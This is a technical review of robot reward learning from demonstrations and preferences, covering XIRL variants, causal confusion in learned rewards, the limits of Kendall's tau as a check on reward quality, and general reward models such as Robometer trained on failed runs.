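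Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, need almost no quality labels if they know who recorded each step. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same good policy with the same poor one, in different proportions. They train a classifier to predict the demonstrator from the step, and their program alternates between scoring the steps and estimating each person's skill. The data alone don't show which policy is the good one, so an expert checks a few steps. Pan and colleagues used five checked steps, but one worked about as well.

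In their hardest test, six simulated demonstrators took only 5 to 15 per cent of their steps from the good policy. The method scored 5,932 on Ant. Its closest rival, behaviour cloning, scored 1,473, and GAIL trained on the good steps alone scored 5,542. The test suited the method, because the researchers set one parameter to the true average share of good steps and the data followed the assumed mixture exactly, whereas six real operators would each make their own kinds of mistakes.

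IRL from labelled failures needs only a mark of success or failure for each recording. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a 2016 method by Shiarlis and colleagues that extends maximum-entropy IRL. The method looks for a policy whose features, such as the number of pens in the glass, match the average of the successes and differ from the average of the failures. If successful and failed runs both pick up five pens, but only the successful runs leave them in the glass, the number of pens in the glass separates the two groups. The engineer has to supply features that capture the difference, and the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them.

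### When the judge is wrong

People also make mistakes when they rank demonstrations, but T-REX can tolerate some of them. Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring demonstrations in a Hopper ranking, and performance held up until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. They also paid online workers to compare Atari recordings, collected six answers per pair and used the most common one. These labels were between 58.6 and 88.1 per cent correct, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games, including one where only 63 per cent of the labels were correct, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro, which had the least accurate labels.

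Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found much less tolerance for errors in preferences than the T-REX result suggests. Policies became much worse when simulated judges flipped 10 per cent of their answers at random, chose probabilistically, gave less weight to early events or skipped pairs in which both runs were poor. The kind of error may explain some of the disagreement, since swapping neighbours in a ranking mostly confuses runs of similar quality, while random flips also reverse the obvious cases.

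A person might naturally skip pairs of poor runs, and the remaining labels were all correct. The reward trained on them predicted new comparisons at least as well as one trained on perfect labels, but it led to a far worse policy. Collecting several answers per pair can't replace comparisons that nobody makes or correct a bias that all the judges share.

### Features that merely accompany success

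Correct labels can still lead to a bad reward, as in the example of the visible hand. Tien and colleagues trained rewards on 52,326 error-free comparisons in three simulated tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
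|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning had successfully optimized the learned reward, since the bad policies earned more of it than the good ones did. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, which earned a learned reward of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for a policy that reached properly. Speed and success were slightly correlated in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far higher than any in that data.

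In most recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. It therefore rated moving the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head even higher than feeding the person. The comparisons contained too few runs with the spoon behind the mouth to expose this error.

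Tien and colleagues call this *causal confusion*, and it limits the case for extrapolation. A reward can score new behavior above the best demonstration because it extends a trend in the demonstrations, whether that trend reflects the task or something that merely correlates with it.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward needs. Leaving out relevant inputs also hurt performance. In a separate feeding test, removing information about the food from the reward model's inputs cut success from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. More data and larger networks didn't solve the scratching task, but adding an input for whether a scratch had occurred improved performance drastically.

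### Keeping the reward accurate where the robot goes

As a remedy, Tien and colleagues tried a penalty for straying from the situations in the training data, but the robot exploited the penalty too and did even worse. More recent work changes where the labels come from or how the robot uses the reward.

*TROFI* (2025) needs rankings for only a subset of a large dataset. It trains a T-REX reward on that subset, uses the reward to score every recorded step, and then applies offline reinforcement learning. Training offline should give the policy fewer opportunities to exploit reward errors in unfamiliar states.

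Another approach collects labels while the robot practises. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes training a real robot on five tasks, with a person taking over when it goes wrong. The program treats each intervention as a preference, which it uses to locate the poor parts of an attempt and correct the robot's value estimates. The labels concern situations that the robot actually reaches, which a ranking of old recordings can't ensure, but someone has to supervise the training.

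*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses gaps in the demonstrations. A person carrying a coffee cup across a cluttered table may attend to some features of the task and neglect others, which leaves the reward weights of the neglected features uncertain. The program identifies these features and requests more demonstrations that focus on them. In the feeding example, it could request runs that start behind the head, if its list of features let it detect that they were missing.

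## What happened when XIRL and its alternatives were trained on mixed-quality data

Mattson and colleagues trained XIRL on videos of three robot bodies sweeping blocks into a zone with varying success, then used the resulting reward to train a fourth. The fourth body never brought a block close to the zone. The researchers also tried several ways of adding judgements about which videos were better. Two of these recovered much of the lost performance, although neither matched XIRL trained only on successful runs. One of the two scored lower than plain XIRL on the usual tests of reward accuracy, so anyone relying on those tests would have chosen the worse reward.

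### Demonstrations spoiled on purpose

Mattson and colleagues recorded 600 runs for each of the four X-MAGICAL bodies, using trained policies with increasing amounts of random action. They kept 400 of each body's runs for testing, leaving 200 for training. The runs are split evenly by the number of blocks delivered, so about 50 of each body's training runs end with all three blocks in the zone and about 50 end with none.

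The researchers learned the rewards from 600 training videos of the gripper, the short stick and the long stick. About 150 of the videos show complete successes. They then trained a policy for the medium stick with each reward for 250,000 steps, using the same learning algorithm and settings as the original XIRL work. Every 5,000 steps, they ran the policy 50 times and measured the true reward it collected. They repeated the training with five random seeds and averaged the results.

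A program stood in for the human judge and compared videos by their average true reward per step, because the long stick's runs are shorter than the others. This standard generally favours runs that deliver more blocks, but it also favours early delivery. For example, a 100-step run that delivers two blocks at step 50 and the third at step 90 has an average reward of 0.367. A run of the same length that delivers two blocks at step 44 and never delivers the third averages 0.373, so the program would rank it higher.

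### Four ways of using the judgements

*X-RLHF* (cross-embodiment reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a network to map each frame directly to a reward, without embeddings. Training fits these rewards to preference labels with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, as in T-REX. (The loss printed in the paper would be the same whichever video the judge preferred, which is presumably a misprint.) The two videos in a comparison can show different bodies, so the network has to score a video of a gripper succeeding above one of a stick failing.

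When comparing videos of different bodies, the labels depend on the average reward per step, but the Bradley-Terry model adds up the reward over the whole video. The two can therefore rank runs of different lengths differently. For example, a 50-frame run with an average of 0.5 has a total of 25, while a 100-frame run with an average of 0.3 has a total of 30. The label ranks the shorter run higher, but the model would rank the longer one higher even with the true reward function.

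*XPrefs* tries to combine preferences with XIRL's reward, $-\lVert\phi(s) - g\rVert^2$, by training the encoder $\phi$ on preference labels. This is difficult because the goal embedding $g$ is also an output of the encoder, so it moves whenever the encoder changes. Mattson and colleagues tried recalculating $g$ every 4, 8, 400 or 1,000 training steps, and training was unstable with all four intervals. With the 1,000-step interval, the loss jumped at every recalculation.

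Keeping $g$ fixed made training stable but also made the goal irrelevant. If we write $\phi'(s) = \phi(s) - g$, the reward becomes

$$r(s) = -\lVert \phi'(s) \rVert^2$$

and $g$ has disappeared. The encoder can make this substitution simply by changing a constant in its last layer. The result can be any reward function that never rises above zero. For videos of equal length, that limit has almost no effect, because subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. XPrefs is therefore X-RLHF in another form. In the experiment, XPrefs trained the medium stick about as well as X-RLHF did, whether $g$ came from real goal images or was simply set to zero.

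*XTriplets* avoids the moving goal by training the encoder first and calculating the goal embedding afterwards. It adapts a method called RAPL, from Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*. The judge ranks three videos, $v_i \succ v_j \succ v_k$, and training places the best one closer to the middle one than to the worst. In RAPL's form, the probability to maximise is

$$P = \frac{e^{-d(v_i, v_j)}}{e^{-d(v_i, v_j)} + e^{-d(v_i, v_k)}}$$

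where $d$ is the distance between the embeddings of two videos. If the best video is at distance 1 from the middle one and distance 3 from the worst, $P$ is 0.88. RAPL measures $d$ by optimal transport, while XTriplets uses ordinary straight-line distance.

*XIRL-Buckets* keeps XIRL's temporal cycle-consistency (TCC) training but aligns frames only between videos of similar quality. The judge grades each video, and the program groups the videos by grade. Training therefore no longer tries to match a failed run's last frames with a successful run's. Mattson and colleagues suggest a five-point scale for human judges, but in the experiment they used the true reward to sort 576 of the 600 videos into 18 groups of 32.

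| Method | Judgement | Number used |
|---|---|---|
| X-RLHF | Which of two videos is better | 5,000 |
| XTriplets | The order of three videos | 128,000 (4,000 batches of 32) |
| XIRL-Buckets | A grade for one video | About 600 |

No team could collect XTriplets' labels by hand. Each triplet provides labels for up to three pairs of videos, or up to 384,000 pairs in all. The 600 videos form only 179,700 different pairs, so the program must have used many of them more than once.

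Mattson and colleagues point out that grading used an order of magnitude fewer labels than comparing, but sorting videos correctly into 18 equal grades is harder than choosing the better of two. Someone making only pairwise choices would need at least 2,300 of them to produce those groups. A five-point scale would be easier to use, but the experiment didn't test it.

### How the medium stick did

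When trained on the reward learned from successful videos, the medium stick pushed all three blocks into the zone quickly and consistently. It did better than a medium stick trained on the true reward, which stays at zero until the first block arrives. XIRL's reward rose throughout a successful run, even while the robot drove away from the zone to fetch more blocks.

X-RLHF came next, slightly ahead of XIRL-Buckets. There was a noticeable gap between these two and XIRL trained on successes. The X-RLHF reward closely resembled the true one, rising when a block entered the zone and hardly changing in between. The medium stick learned to push as many blocks as it could in one sweep. The reward provided little incentive to deliver more blocks after the second, which may partly reflect the judge's preference for early delivery over complete delivery.

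XTriplets did poorly, but Mattson and colleagues are inconsistent about how poorly. They say in one passage that it did as well as a simple goal classifier, and in another that it did far better. The goal classifier learned to tell images of the finished task from frames in the mixed-quality videos, and its estimate that an image showed the finished task served as the reward. About a quarter of those videos end with the task finished, so images of success appeared in training as examples of both success and failure, which put the classifier at a disadvantage.

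XTriplets' result was surprising because RAPL had worked well in the same simulator. Tian and colleagues trained RAPL's encoder on 150 simulated triplets of a short stick that had to push objects together as a group. A medium stick using the resulting reward succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, more often than the short stick. But RAPL's reward depended on good demonstrators because it compared each attempt with ten expert demonstrations, whereas XTriplets measured the distance to images of the goal. The two methods also differ in their distance measure and in the number of bodies in the training data. Mattson and colleagues suspect that the distance measure or the mixed data explains the different results, but they tested neither.

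Ties between videos may have added to the problem. If a quarter of the runs earn no reward, about 16 per cent of random triplets contain at least two such runs. The program has no basis for ranking those two runs, but the loss still pulls the best video towards one and away from the other.

The two experiments also gave conflicting results for rewards learned directly from preferences. Tian and colleagues found that such a reward was competitive in X-MAGICAL when the body stayed the same, and *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) repeats that finding. When the body changed, this reward rarely led to any success. X-RLHF's reward did transfer, but X-RLHF used videos of three bodies instead of one and over 30 times as many labels. Either difference could explain why the results conflict.

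### Why plain XIRL failed

Plain XIRL sets its goal embedding by averaging over the last frames of all its videos. Here, equal numbers of videos end with zero, one, two and three blocks in the zone, so even an embedding that measured progress perfectly would place the goal at one and a half blocks. Mattson and colleagues removed this problem by giving XIRL the same separate images of the finished task that the other methods used. The failure they observed therefore came from the encoder, and the experiment doesn't show how much worse the usual goal average would make it.

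They attribute this to TCC matching the last frames of failed runs with those of successful runs, which made every ending look like a finished task. As evidence, they plot the learned rewards over one failed run and one successful run. In the failed run, the reward from plain XIRL rises sharply towards the end, although the robot has accomplished nothing. Two runs are weak evidence, but the curve has the shape we would expect if their explanation were correct.

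XIRL-Buckets is a stronger test because it used nearly the same videos as plain XIRL, with the same training objective and goal images. The main difference is that it never aligned a poor run with a good one. It achieved one of the better results, whereas plain XIRL failed completely, so aligning runs of different quality is the most likely cause of that failure.

The comparison omits a simpler method, which is to train ordinary XIRL on only the successful videos. Anyone who can sort 600 videos into 18 grades can also pick out the 150 or so successes. If this worked as well as XIRL-Buckets, the failed videos would have added nothing. According to the paper, the benchmark XIRL was trained on 200 successful videos per body, four times as many successes as the mixed dataset contains. The remaining gap between that benchmark and the methods for mixed data could therefore be due to having fewer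 successes as well as to including failures.

### Scoring a reward by how it ranks runs

Testing a learned reward by training a policy is slow, so researchers often check first whether the reward ranks recorded runs correctly. For each body, Mattson and colleagues ranked its 400 test runs by total learned reward and by total true reward, then compared the two rankings.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs of runs that the true and learned rewards put in the same order. *Kendall's tau*, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Suppose the true order of four runs is A, B, C, D and the learned order is A, C, B, D. The two orders match on five of the six pairs, so pairwise accuracy is 83 per cent and tau is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

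Some runs have equal true rewards, and a common version called tau-b allows for this. In the notation of *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), it is

$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs in the right order, $Q$ is the number in the wrong order, $X_0$ is the number tied only under the learned reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only under the true one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed this measure so that engineers could check a reward against human preferences.

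| Reward | How the medium stick did | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos only | Best | 0.78 | 84% |
| X-RLHF | Good | 0.80 | 85% |
| XIRL-Buckets | Good, slightly behind X-RLHF | 0.52 | 71% |
| XTriplets | Poor | 0.44 | 67% |
| Goal classifier | Poor | 0.61 | 76% |
| XIRL, mixed-quality videos | Worst, no block near the zone | 0.61 | 75% |

The scores are for the medium stick, which was absent from reward training. X-RLHF ranked runs slightly better than XIRL trained on successes but led to a worse policy. Of the two versions of XIRL trained on mixed data, XIRL-Buckets had the lower scores but led to a far better policy.

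The tau scores are still somewhat informative. In pairwise comparisons of the six rewards, excluding ties, the reward with the higher tau trained the better policy in 9 of 13 pairs. The two rewards with the highest tau were also among the three that worked. But tau fails in the lower half of the table, where an engineer relying on it would have rejected XIRL-Buckets and kept a reward that taught the robot nothing.

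The reversal also depends partly on which body performs the test runs. With the long stick, plain XIRL had a tau of 0.69 and XIRL-Buckets 0.53. XIRL-Buckets was slightly ahead with the gripper, 0.58 to 0.57, and with the short stick, 0.60 to 0.57. The paper gives no margin of error for these scores, and the five random seeds capture only the randomness in policy training. Retraining the encoders might change the order of rewards with close scores, but it is unlikely to change the broader finding that a policy can fail completely even when its reward has a tau of about 0.6.

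### A perfect ranking that trains a useless policy

An invented example shows how this can happen. Every run lasts 100 steps, and delivering the blocks takes at least 50. The true reward is 1 for each step with all the blocks in the zone. In every recording, good or bad, the robot spends the last ten steps in the same resting position. The learned reward equals the true reward plus a mistaken bonus of 2 for each step in that position.

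| Behaviour | True total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded: blocks delivered at step 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Recorded: blocks delivered at step 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Recorded: no blocks delivered | 0 | 20 |
| New: blocks delivered at step 50, then rest | 50 | 150 |
| New: rest from step 5 onwards | 0 | 190 |

The bonus adds 20 to every recorded run, so it can't affect their order. Tau is 1 and pairwise accuracy is 100 per cent. But a robot that practises with this reward earns the most by going straight to the resting position and ignoring the blocks.

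Plain XIRL's reward has a similar fault if it treats the end of any run as a success. The total reward for a run doesn't show which frames it came from, and a false bonus in the last few frames barely changes it. But reinforcement learning trains the policy to reach the states in those frames and stay there. Mattson and colleagues note more generally that a reward can correlate strongly with the true one even if it is wrong about a small but critical set of states.

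Tau also doesn't measure how well a learned reward ranks runs that earn no true reward, though a robot depends on that ranking at the start of practice, before it has delivered its first block. If a quarter of the 400 test runs earn no true reward, 4,950 of the 79,800 pairs are ties, or about 6 per cent. (This would explain why the pairwise accuracies in the table are about five points lower than the taus would imply without ties.) Tied pairs count as neither right nor wrong in $P - Q$, so a learned reward could favour the most useless of these runs over one that nearly pushed a block in, and its tau would be the same.

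The way XIRL-Buckets is trained may explain its low tau. The method aligns only videos from the same group, and such pairs make up about 5 per cent of all the pairs in its training data. Nothing in training makes scores comparable across groups, but nearly all the pairs in a ranking test are runs of clearly different quality. The groups of successful videos could still teach the encoder how a good run progresses from start to finish, which is what the medium stick needed. The experiment doesn't confirm this explanation.

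Mattson and colleagues don't report whether plain XIRL's learned reward was higher for the failed policy or for a competent one, which would have helped to separate a bad reward from a failure of reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues made this comparison in their own study and found that the failed policy scored higher. The same result for plain XIRL would mean that the reward was at fault. If the competent policy scored higher, the robot would have failed to find behaviour that the reward favoured.

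### When the differences are too small to learn from

The goal classifier had the same tau as plain XIRL but may have failed for the opposite reason. A classifier can assign a probability of 0.0001 to an empty zone and 0.0002 to a nearly delivered block. That order is correct under a ranking test, but the difference is too small to guide a robot.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a version of this for language models. They consider the *variance* of the reward over the outputs that a model is currently likely to produce. If $V$ is the average variance at the start of training, the time needed to improve performance by a given amount is at least proportional to

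$$V^{-1/3}$$

so a reward with a thousandth of the variance raises this minimum tenfold. The result holds however accurately the reward ranks outputs. In the extreme case, a perfectly accurate reward can train a model far more slowly than one that gets almost every pair wrong.

Variance depends on the learner as well as the reward, so a reward that works for one model may be nearly flat for another. In experiments, Razin and colleagues found that a substitute reward with higher variance can train a model better than the true reward. XIRL's advantage over the sparse true reward in the sweeping task looks similar, but the theorem doesn't cover that task because it concerns a different kind of reinforcement learning.

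Low variance can't explain what happened to plain XIRL, because its reward changed a great deal during a run. A ranking test can therefore miss two faults, since it doesn't measure the size of the differences or cover states that the test runs rarely visit.

### Where accuracy does predict performance

Another robotics experiment found that a reward model's accuracy predicted policy performance well. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score recordings of complete runs from 1 to 5. They saved versions from several stages of training, measured each version's average error on recordings left out of training, and used each to improve policies for three robomimic tasks. The correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.83.

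Three differences may explain the contrast with the sweeping task. Lee and colleagues compared versions of one model, which probably shared the same strengths and weaknesses, whereas the six rewards for sweeping came from quite different methods. Lee and colleagues' policies had also learned from demonstrations beforehand, so practice began close to the demonstrated behaviour. Finally, each run received a single score at the end, so a robot couldn't keep collecting reward by staying in one position, as it can in the invented example.

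Evidence from physical robots is less encouraging. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) adapted one reward model with several kinds of failure data and tested the adapted versions on 250 recorded attempts by other policies. They conclude that scores such as Kendall's tau only loosely predict success in reinforcement learning. On a sample recording of a pouring task, a version adapted with simulated failures gave nearly the same rewards as the original model, yet the robot trained with it succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 35 per cent for the original. Chance could explain that gap, since each was tested on only 20 attempts. The robot's reward also included a human's verdict on whether each attempt had succeeded, so the learned reward wasn't solely responsible for the result.

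The choice of test runs also matters. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) reports that its reward model ranked moments within expert runs much better than moments within random ones, although it had trained on both. Differences in true reward are smaller in random runs, and a robot that learns from scratch begins with random behaviour. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that, for language models, accuracy on a general benchmark predicted improvement much less well than accuracy on examples from the model's own training. Higher benchmark scores were even associated with smaller improvements.

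Mattson and colleagues drew their test runs from the same degraded policies as their training runs. Testing on runs the medium stick produced while learning the task would have been more informative. In simulation, they could have labelled those runs automatically using the true reward, but on a real robot someone would have to judge them.

A successful policy doesn't prove that its reward is accurate either, as *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes. The XIRL-Buckets reward, for example, was good enough to train the medium stick, but its tau of 0.52 makes it a poor choice for sorting recordings by quality.

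### Conditions that favoured the labelled methods

The simulated judge never made careless mistakes, whereas real judges disagree and overlook things. The demonstrators' errors were random, so the data don't include systematic errors, such as an operator always misjudging the same movement. The only task was a two-dimensional game with a clear goal, and every video showed it from the same overhead view.

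The medium stick was probably also the easiest body to hold out. Its length is between those of the short and long sticks, which were both in the training videos, and all three have the same actions. It is therefore unsurprising that its tau scores were mostly similar to those for the training bodies. Nobody has reported how the gripper would do with a reward learned only from mixed-quality demonstrations by sticks.

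Finally, each robot body had the same mixture of good and bad runs, which is rare in real collections. If most of the successes came from one body, X-RLHF could learn to reward that body's appearance, as in the visible-hand example.

XIRL-Buckets would face a different problem, because sorting videos by quality would also sort them by body. The top groups might contain only long sticks and the bottom groups only grippers, and TCC would then have no pairs for learning how one body's progress corresponds to another's. Grading each video against the best its own body can do would keep different bodies in the same groups, but the judge would have to know how well each body can perform.

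## Training general robot reward models on failures as well as successes

XIRL and the methods compared by Mattson and colleagues each learn a reward for one task from videos of that task. A general robot reward model should also work for tasks, scenes and robots that were not in its training data. Most such models start from a *vision-language model*, a network trained on large collections of images and text. Further training on robot recordings teaches the model to take a video and an instruction, such as "put the pen in the cup", and estimate how much of the task is complete at each frame. A robot can use that estimate as its reward.

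### Using the clock as a progress label

To train such a model, engineers need a *progress label* for each frame, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the task is done. Judging every frame by eye would take far too long, so they usually calculate the label from the time. In a video of $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

This formula assumes that every video ends with the task finished and that every frame contributes equally to finishing it. A slow but even pace does no harm, because the formula divides by the length of the video. The labels are badly wrong, however, when the demonstrator drops the pen beside the cup, because the last frame still gets a label of 1.

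Uneven progress also causes errors. Suppose a robot has picked up a pen by frame 20 of a 100-frame video, then fumbles it for 30 frames and ends up holding it exactly as before. The other 70 frames show useful work.

| Frame | Situation | Share of the useful work done | Label $t/T$ | Frames left in the video | Frames of useful work left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Pen in hand | 0.29 | 0.20 | 80 | 50 |
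| 35 | Mid-fumble | 0.29 | 0.35 | 65 | 50 |
| 50 | Pen in hand again | 0.29 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | On the way to the cup | 0.64 | 0.75 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | Pen in the cup | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The label rises from 0.2 at frame 20 to 0.5 at frame 50, so the fumble between them gets credit for 0.3 of the task, even though the two frames look almost the same. A model that scores each image separately can only learn a value between the two labels, but one that also receives the earlier frames can learn to count fumbling as progress.

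Across many videos, these errors largely cancel out unless demonstrators tend to fumble at the same point, such as a difficult grasp.

Some reward models instead learn how many frames are left until the end of the video. Verghese and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* that a hesitation then lowers the value of every earlier state. In the example, frame 20 appears to be 80 frames from the goal instead of 50, while the values from frame 50 onwards are correct. Both kinds of label rely on the demonstrator being near-optimal.

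### A test that a clock would pass

Researchers often evaluate these models by *value-order correlation*, the correlation between predicted progress and frame number in a successful video. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means predicted progress rises steadily. A program that ignored the images and output $t/T$ would score 1. It would also give the last frame of every recording a reward of 1, even when the robot had failed.

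In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) instead compared reward models with human judgements. They used recordings from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at several sites run robot policies and score the results. The models they tested included ReWiND, which learns from robot demonstrations; GVL, which prompts a general-purpose model, in this case GPT-5, to estimate progress; and Dopamine, a vision-language model further trained on progress labels.

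For simple pick-and-place tasks, the three models ranked 72 to 77 per cent of pairs of runs in the same order as the human evaluators. For tool use, the figure was only 52 to 62 per cent, where guessing would get 50. Tian and colleagues also recorded a robot that lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl, despite an instruction not to touch the bowl. All three models gave the run high rewards. The agreement figures may understate how well the models judge individual frames, because the researchers added up each run's rewards, which can favour longer runs.

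Tian and colleagues blame the training data, because most public robot datasets contain almost only successes. To test this, they gave GVL examples of failures along with the video to be scored. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, and adding a reward for each frame of those videos improved it by about 10 per cent even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether such examples would help with new tasks.

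### Making failures out of successes

ReWiND and RoboReward, the model that Lee and colleagues trained to score runs from 1 to 5, both create artificial failures from successful recordings.

ReWiND plays part of a successful video backwards. A clip might show frames 1 to 7 and then frames 6, 5 and 4, so that the robot appears to carry a pen towards the cup and then away from it. As Tian and colleagues describe the training, ReWiND minimises

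$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\left(r_t - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \left(r_t^-\right)^2\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward for frame $t$ of the original video and $r_t^-$ is the prediction for the altered one. The original's rewards should follow the clock, and the altered video's should be zero.

RoboReward creates failure examples by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot placing a cup on a plate is a success for "put the cup on the plate" but a failure for "put the cup in the sink". Lee and colleagues used other vision-language models to write such instructions, including some that the robot only partly completes in the video.

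Reversed videos teach a model that progress can be undone, and changed instructions teach it to check which task the robot is doing. But a reversed grasp looks like a careful release rather than a pen slipping out of the gripper, and a skilful run paired with the wrong instruction still shows skilful movement. Tian and colleagues argue that altered successes can't faithfully represent the mistakes robots make when they act on their own.

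### How Robometer learns from failures

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on real and simulated failures as well as artificial ones. Their dataset contains 1,059,370 recordings of people and 21 types of robot. Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and can take one clip or a pair of clips as input. During training, it minimises the sum of three losses:

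$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

The progress loss uses $t/T$ as the target for successful demonstrations. The model predicts a probability for each of ten levels of progress, and its estimate is the average of those levels weighted by their probabilities. The success loss trains a separate output to recognise when the task is complete. The preference loss trains the model to pick the better of two clips, and a program builds the pairs in three ways.

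| Comparison | Better clip | Worse clip | Progress label for the worse clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different quality | A demonstration, or a run that got further | A failed or less complete attempt at the same instruction | Usually none |
| Different task | A video that matches the instruction | A video of another task | 0 throughout |
| Rewinding | Part of a successful video | The same part, wholly or partly reversed | Falls as the video runs backwards |

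Training on a failed run requires only knowing that it was worse than a success, so nobody has to decide how much of the task it had completed at each frame.

Robometer's network takes two clips as input and outputs a single judgement comparing them, whereas the Bradley-Terry model would score each clip separately and compare the scores. A failed run without a progress label can therefore affect the progress estimates only through the layers that the two outputs share, which make up most of the network. The joint judgement worked better than Bradley-Terry on recordings from new scenes, with a Kendall's tau of 0.64 versus 0.33.

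Robometer still labels progress in successful demonstrations by elapsed time, so its training labels would count the 30-frame fumble as 0.3 of the task. Operators also often keep recording after the task is done, and Liang and colleagues correct for this. They watched ten recordings from each source to find when the task usually ended, and set progress to 1 from that point on. Where the end point varied too much, as in the kitchen videos of people, they used the recordings only for comparisons.

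### What the comparisons and the failures add

Liang and colleagues tested versions of Robometer on recordings from scenes absent from training. The test set includes failed, partly successful and successful attempts at each task. Kendall's tau measures how well the model's final rewards rank those attempts.

| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Average final reward: successes minus failures |
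|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences, no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Value-order correlation hardly changes, although tau roughly doubles, from 0.31 to 0.64. Without ties, this means that the share of pairs in the right order rises from about two-thirds to about 82 per cent. Checking only the correlation would have given no reason to add preferences or failures.

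The correlation of 0.93 hides one weakness. The version trained only on progress labels scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on five of the six robot setups but only 0.20 on a two-armed Trossen robot, which gives a plain average of 0.81. Adding preferences to the training raised the Trossen score to 0.90.

A separate test on a dataset of robot failures shows even more clearly that the two measures can disagree. Without training on that dataset, Robometer had a correlation of 0.65 and a tau of 0.44. Qwen3-VL, which was trained on it, had a higher correlation (0.73) but a tau of only 0.10.

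Artificial failures mattered at least as much as recorded ones. Leaving out the rewound clips lowered tau on the new scenes from 0.64 to 0.48, while leaving out pairs of different quality lowered it only to 0.59 and leaving out pairs of different tasks to 0.56. This weakens the argument that altered successes are a poor substitute for real failures, though the two evidently work best together.

Adding failed runs helped more in simulation. With 1,709 successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, tau on new tasks was 0.63 with progress labels alone and 0.74 with preferences. Adding 1,929 failed runs raised tau to 0.92. However, the researchers made the failures in both the training and test sets by adding random noise to successful actions, so the model was tested on a kind of failure it had already seen.

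Robometer also did better than RoboReward on the new scenes, where the two RoboReward models had taus of 0.50 and 0.47. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, its tau was 0.55, so Robometer's larger dataset accounts for more of the difference than its training method does.

### Training policies with Robometer

In two simulated LIBERO tasks, the version of Robometer with the highest tau also trained policies fastest. Tau was a better guide here than in the sweeping task, perhaps because the LIBERO experiment, like Lee and colleagues' study, compared versions of a single model.

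Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to improve a general-purpose policy on a real robot arm. The robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. It practised for about 40 minutes, with Robometer providing the reward and detecting when an attempt had succeeded. People only reset the scene. Each figure below comes from 20 attempts.

| Task | Before practice | After practice with RoboReward | After practice with Robometer |
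|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Corn into a pot, then lid onto the pot | 20% | 20% | 70% |

During practice on the bowl task, RoboReward reported 51 successes, but 45 of them were false. It often gave the highest score when the robot moved the wrong object. Robometer reported 18 successes, all real. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because Lee and colleagues designed it to score a complete run, not every frame.

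Another experiment comes closer to combining demonstrations of uneven quality with a new robot body. Liang and colleagues used the SO-101, a small robot arm that doesn't appear in Robometer's training data. They recorded 30 successes and 45 failures at putting bread in an oven. In a second, more cluttered scene, they recorded 20 successes and 15 failures for each of three tasks, and the test task was to put a red bowl on a blue plate. They scored all the recordings with Robometer and trained policies with implicit Q-learning, the offline method that Abe and colleagues used on walking robots.

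On average, the policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative, which was either RoboReward or a reward given only at the end of a successful run. The researchers tried three discount factors for each reward and reported the best result. The policy learned from the SO-101's own recordings, so only the reward model had to transfer to a new body. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the robot could learn the task from other bodies' demonstrations alone.

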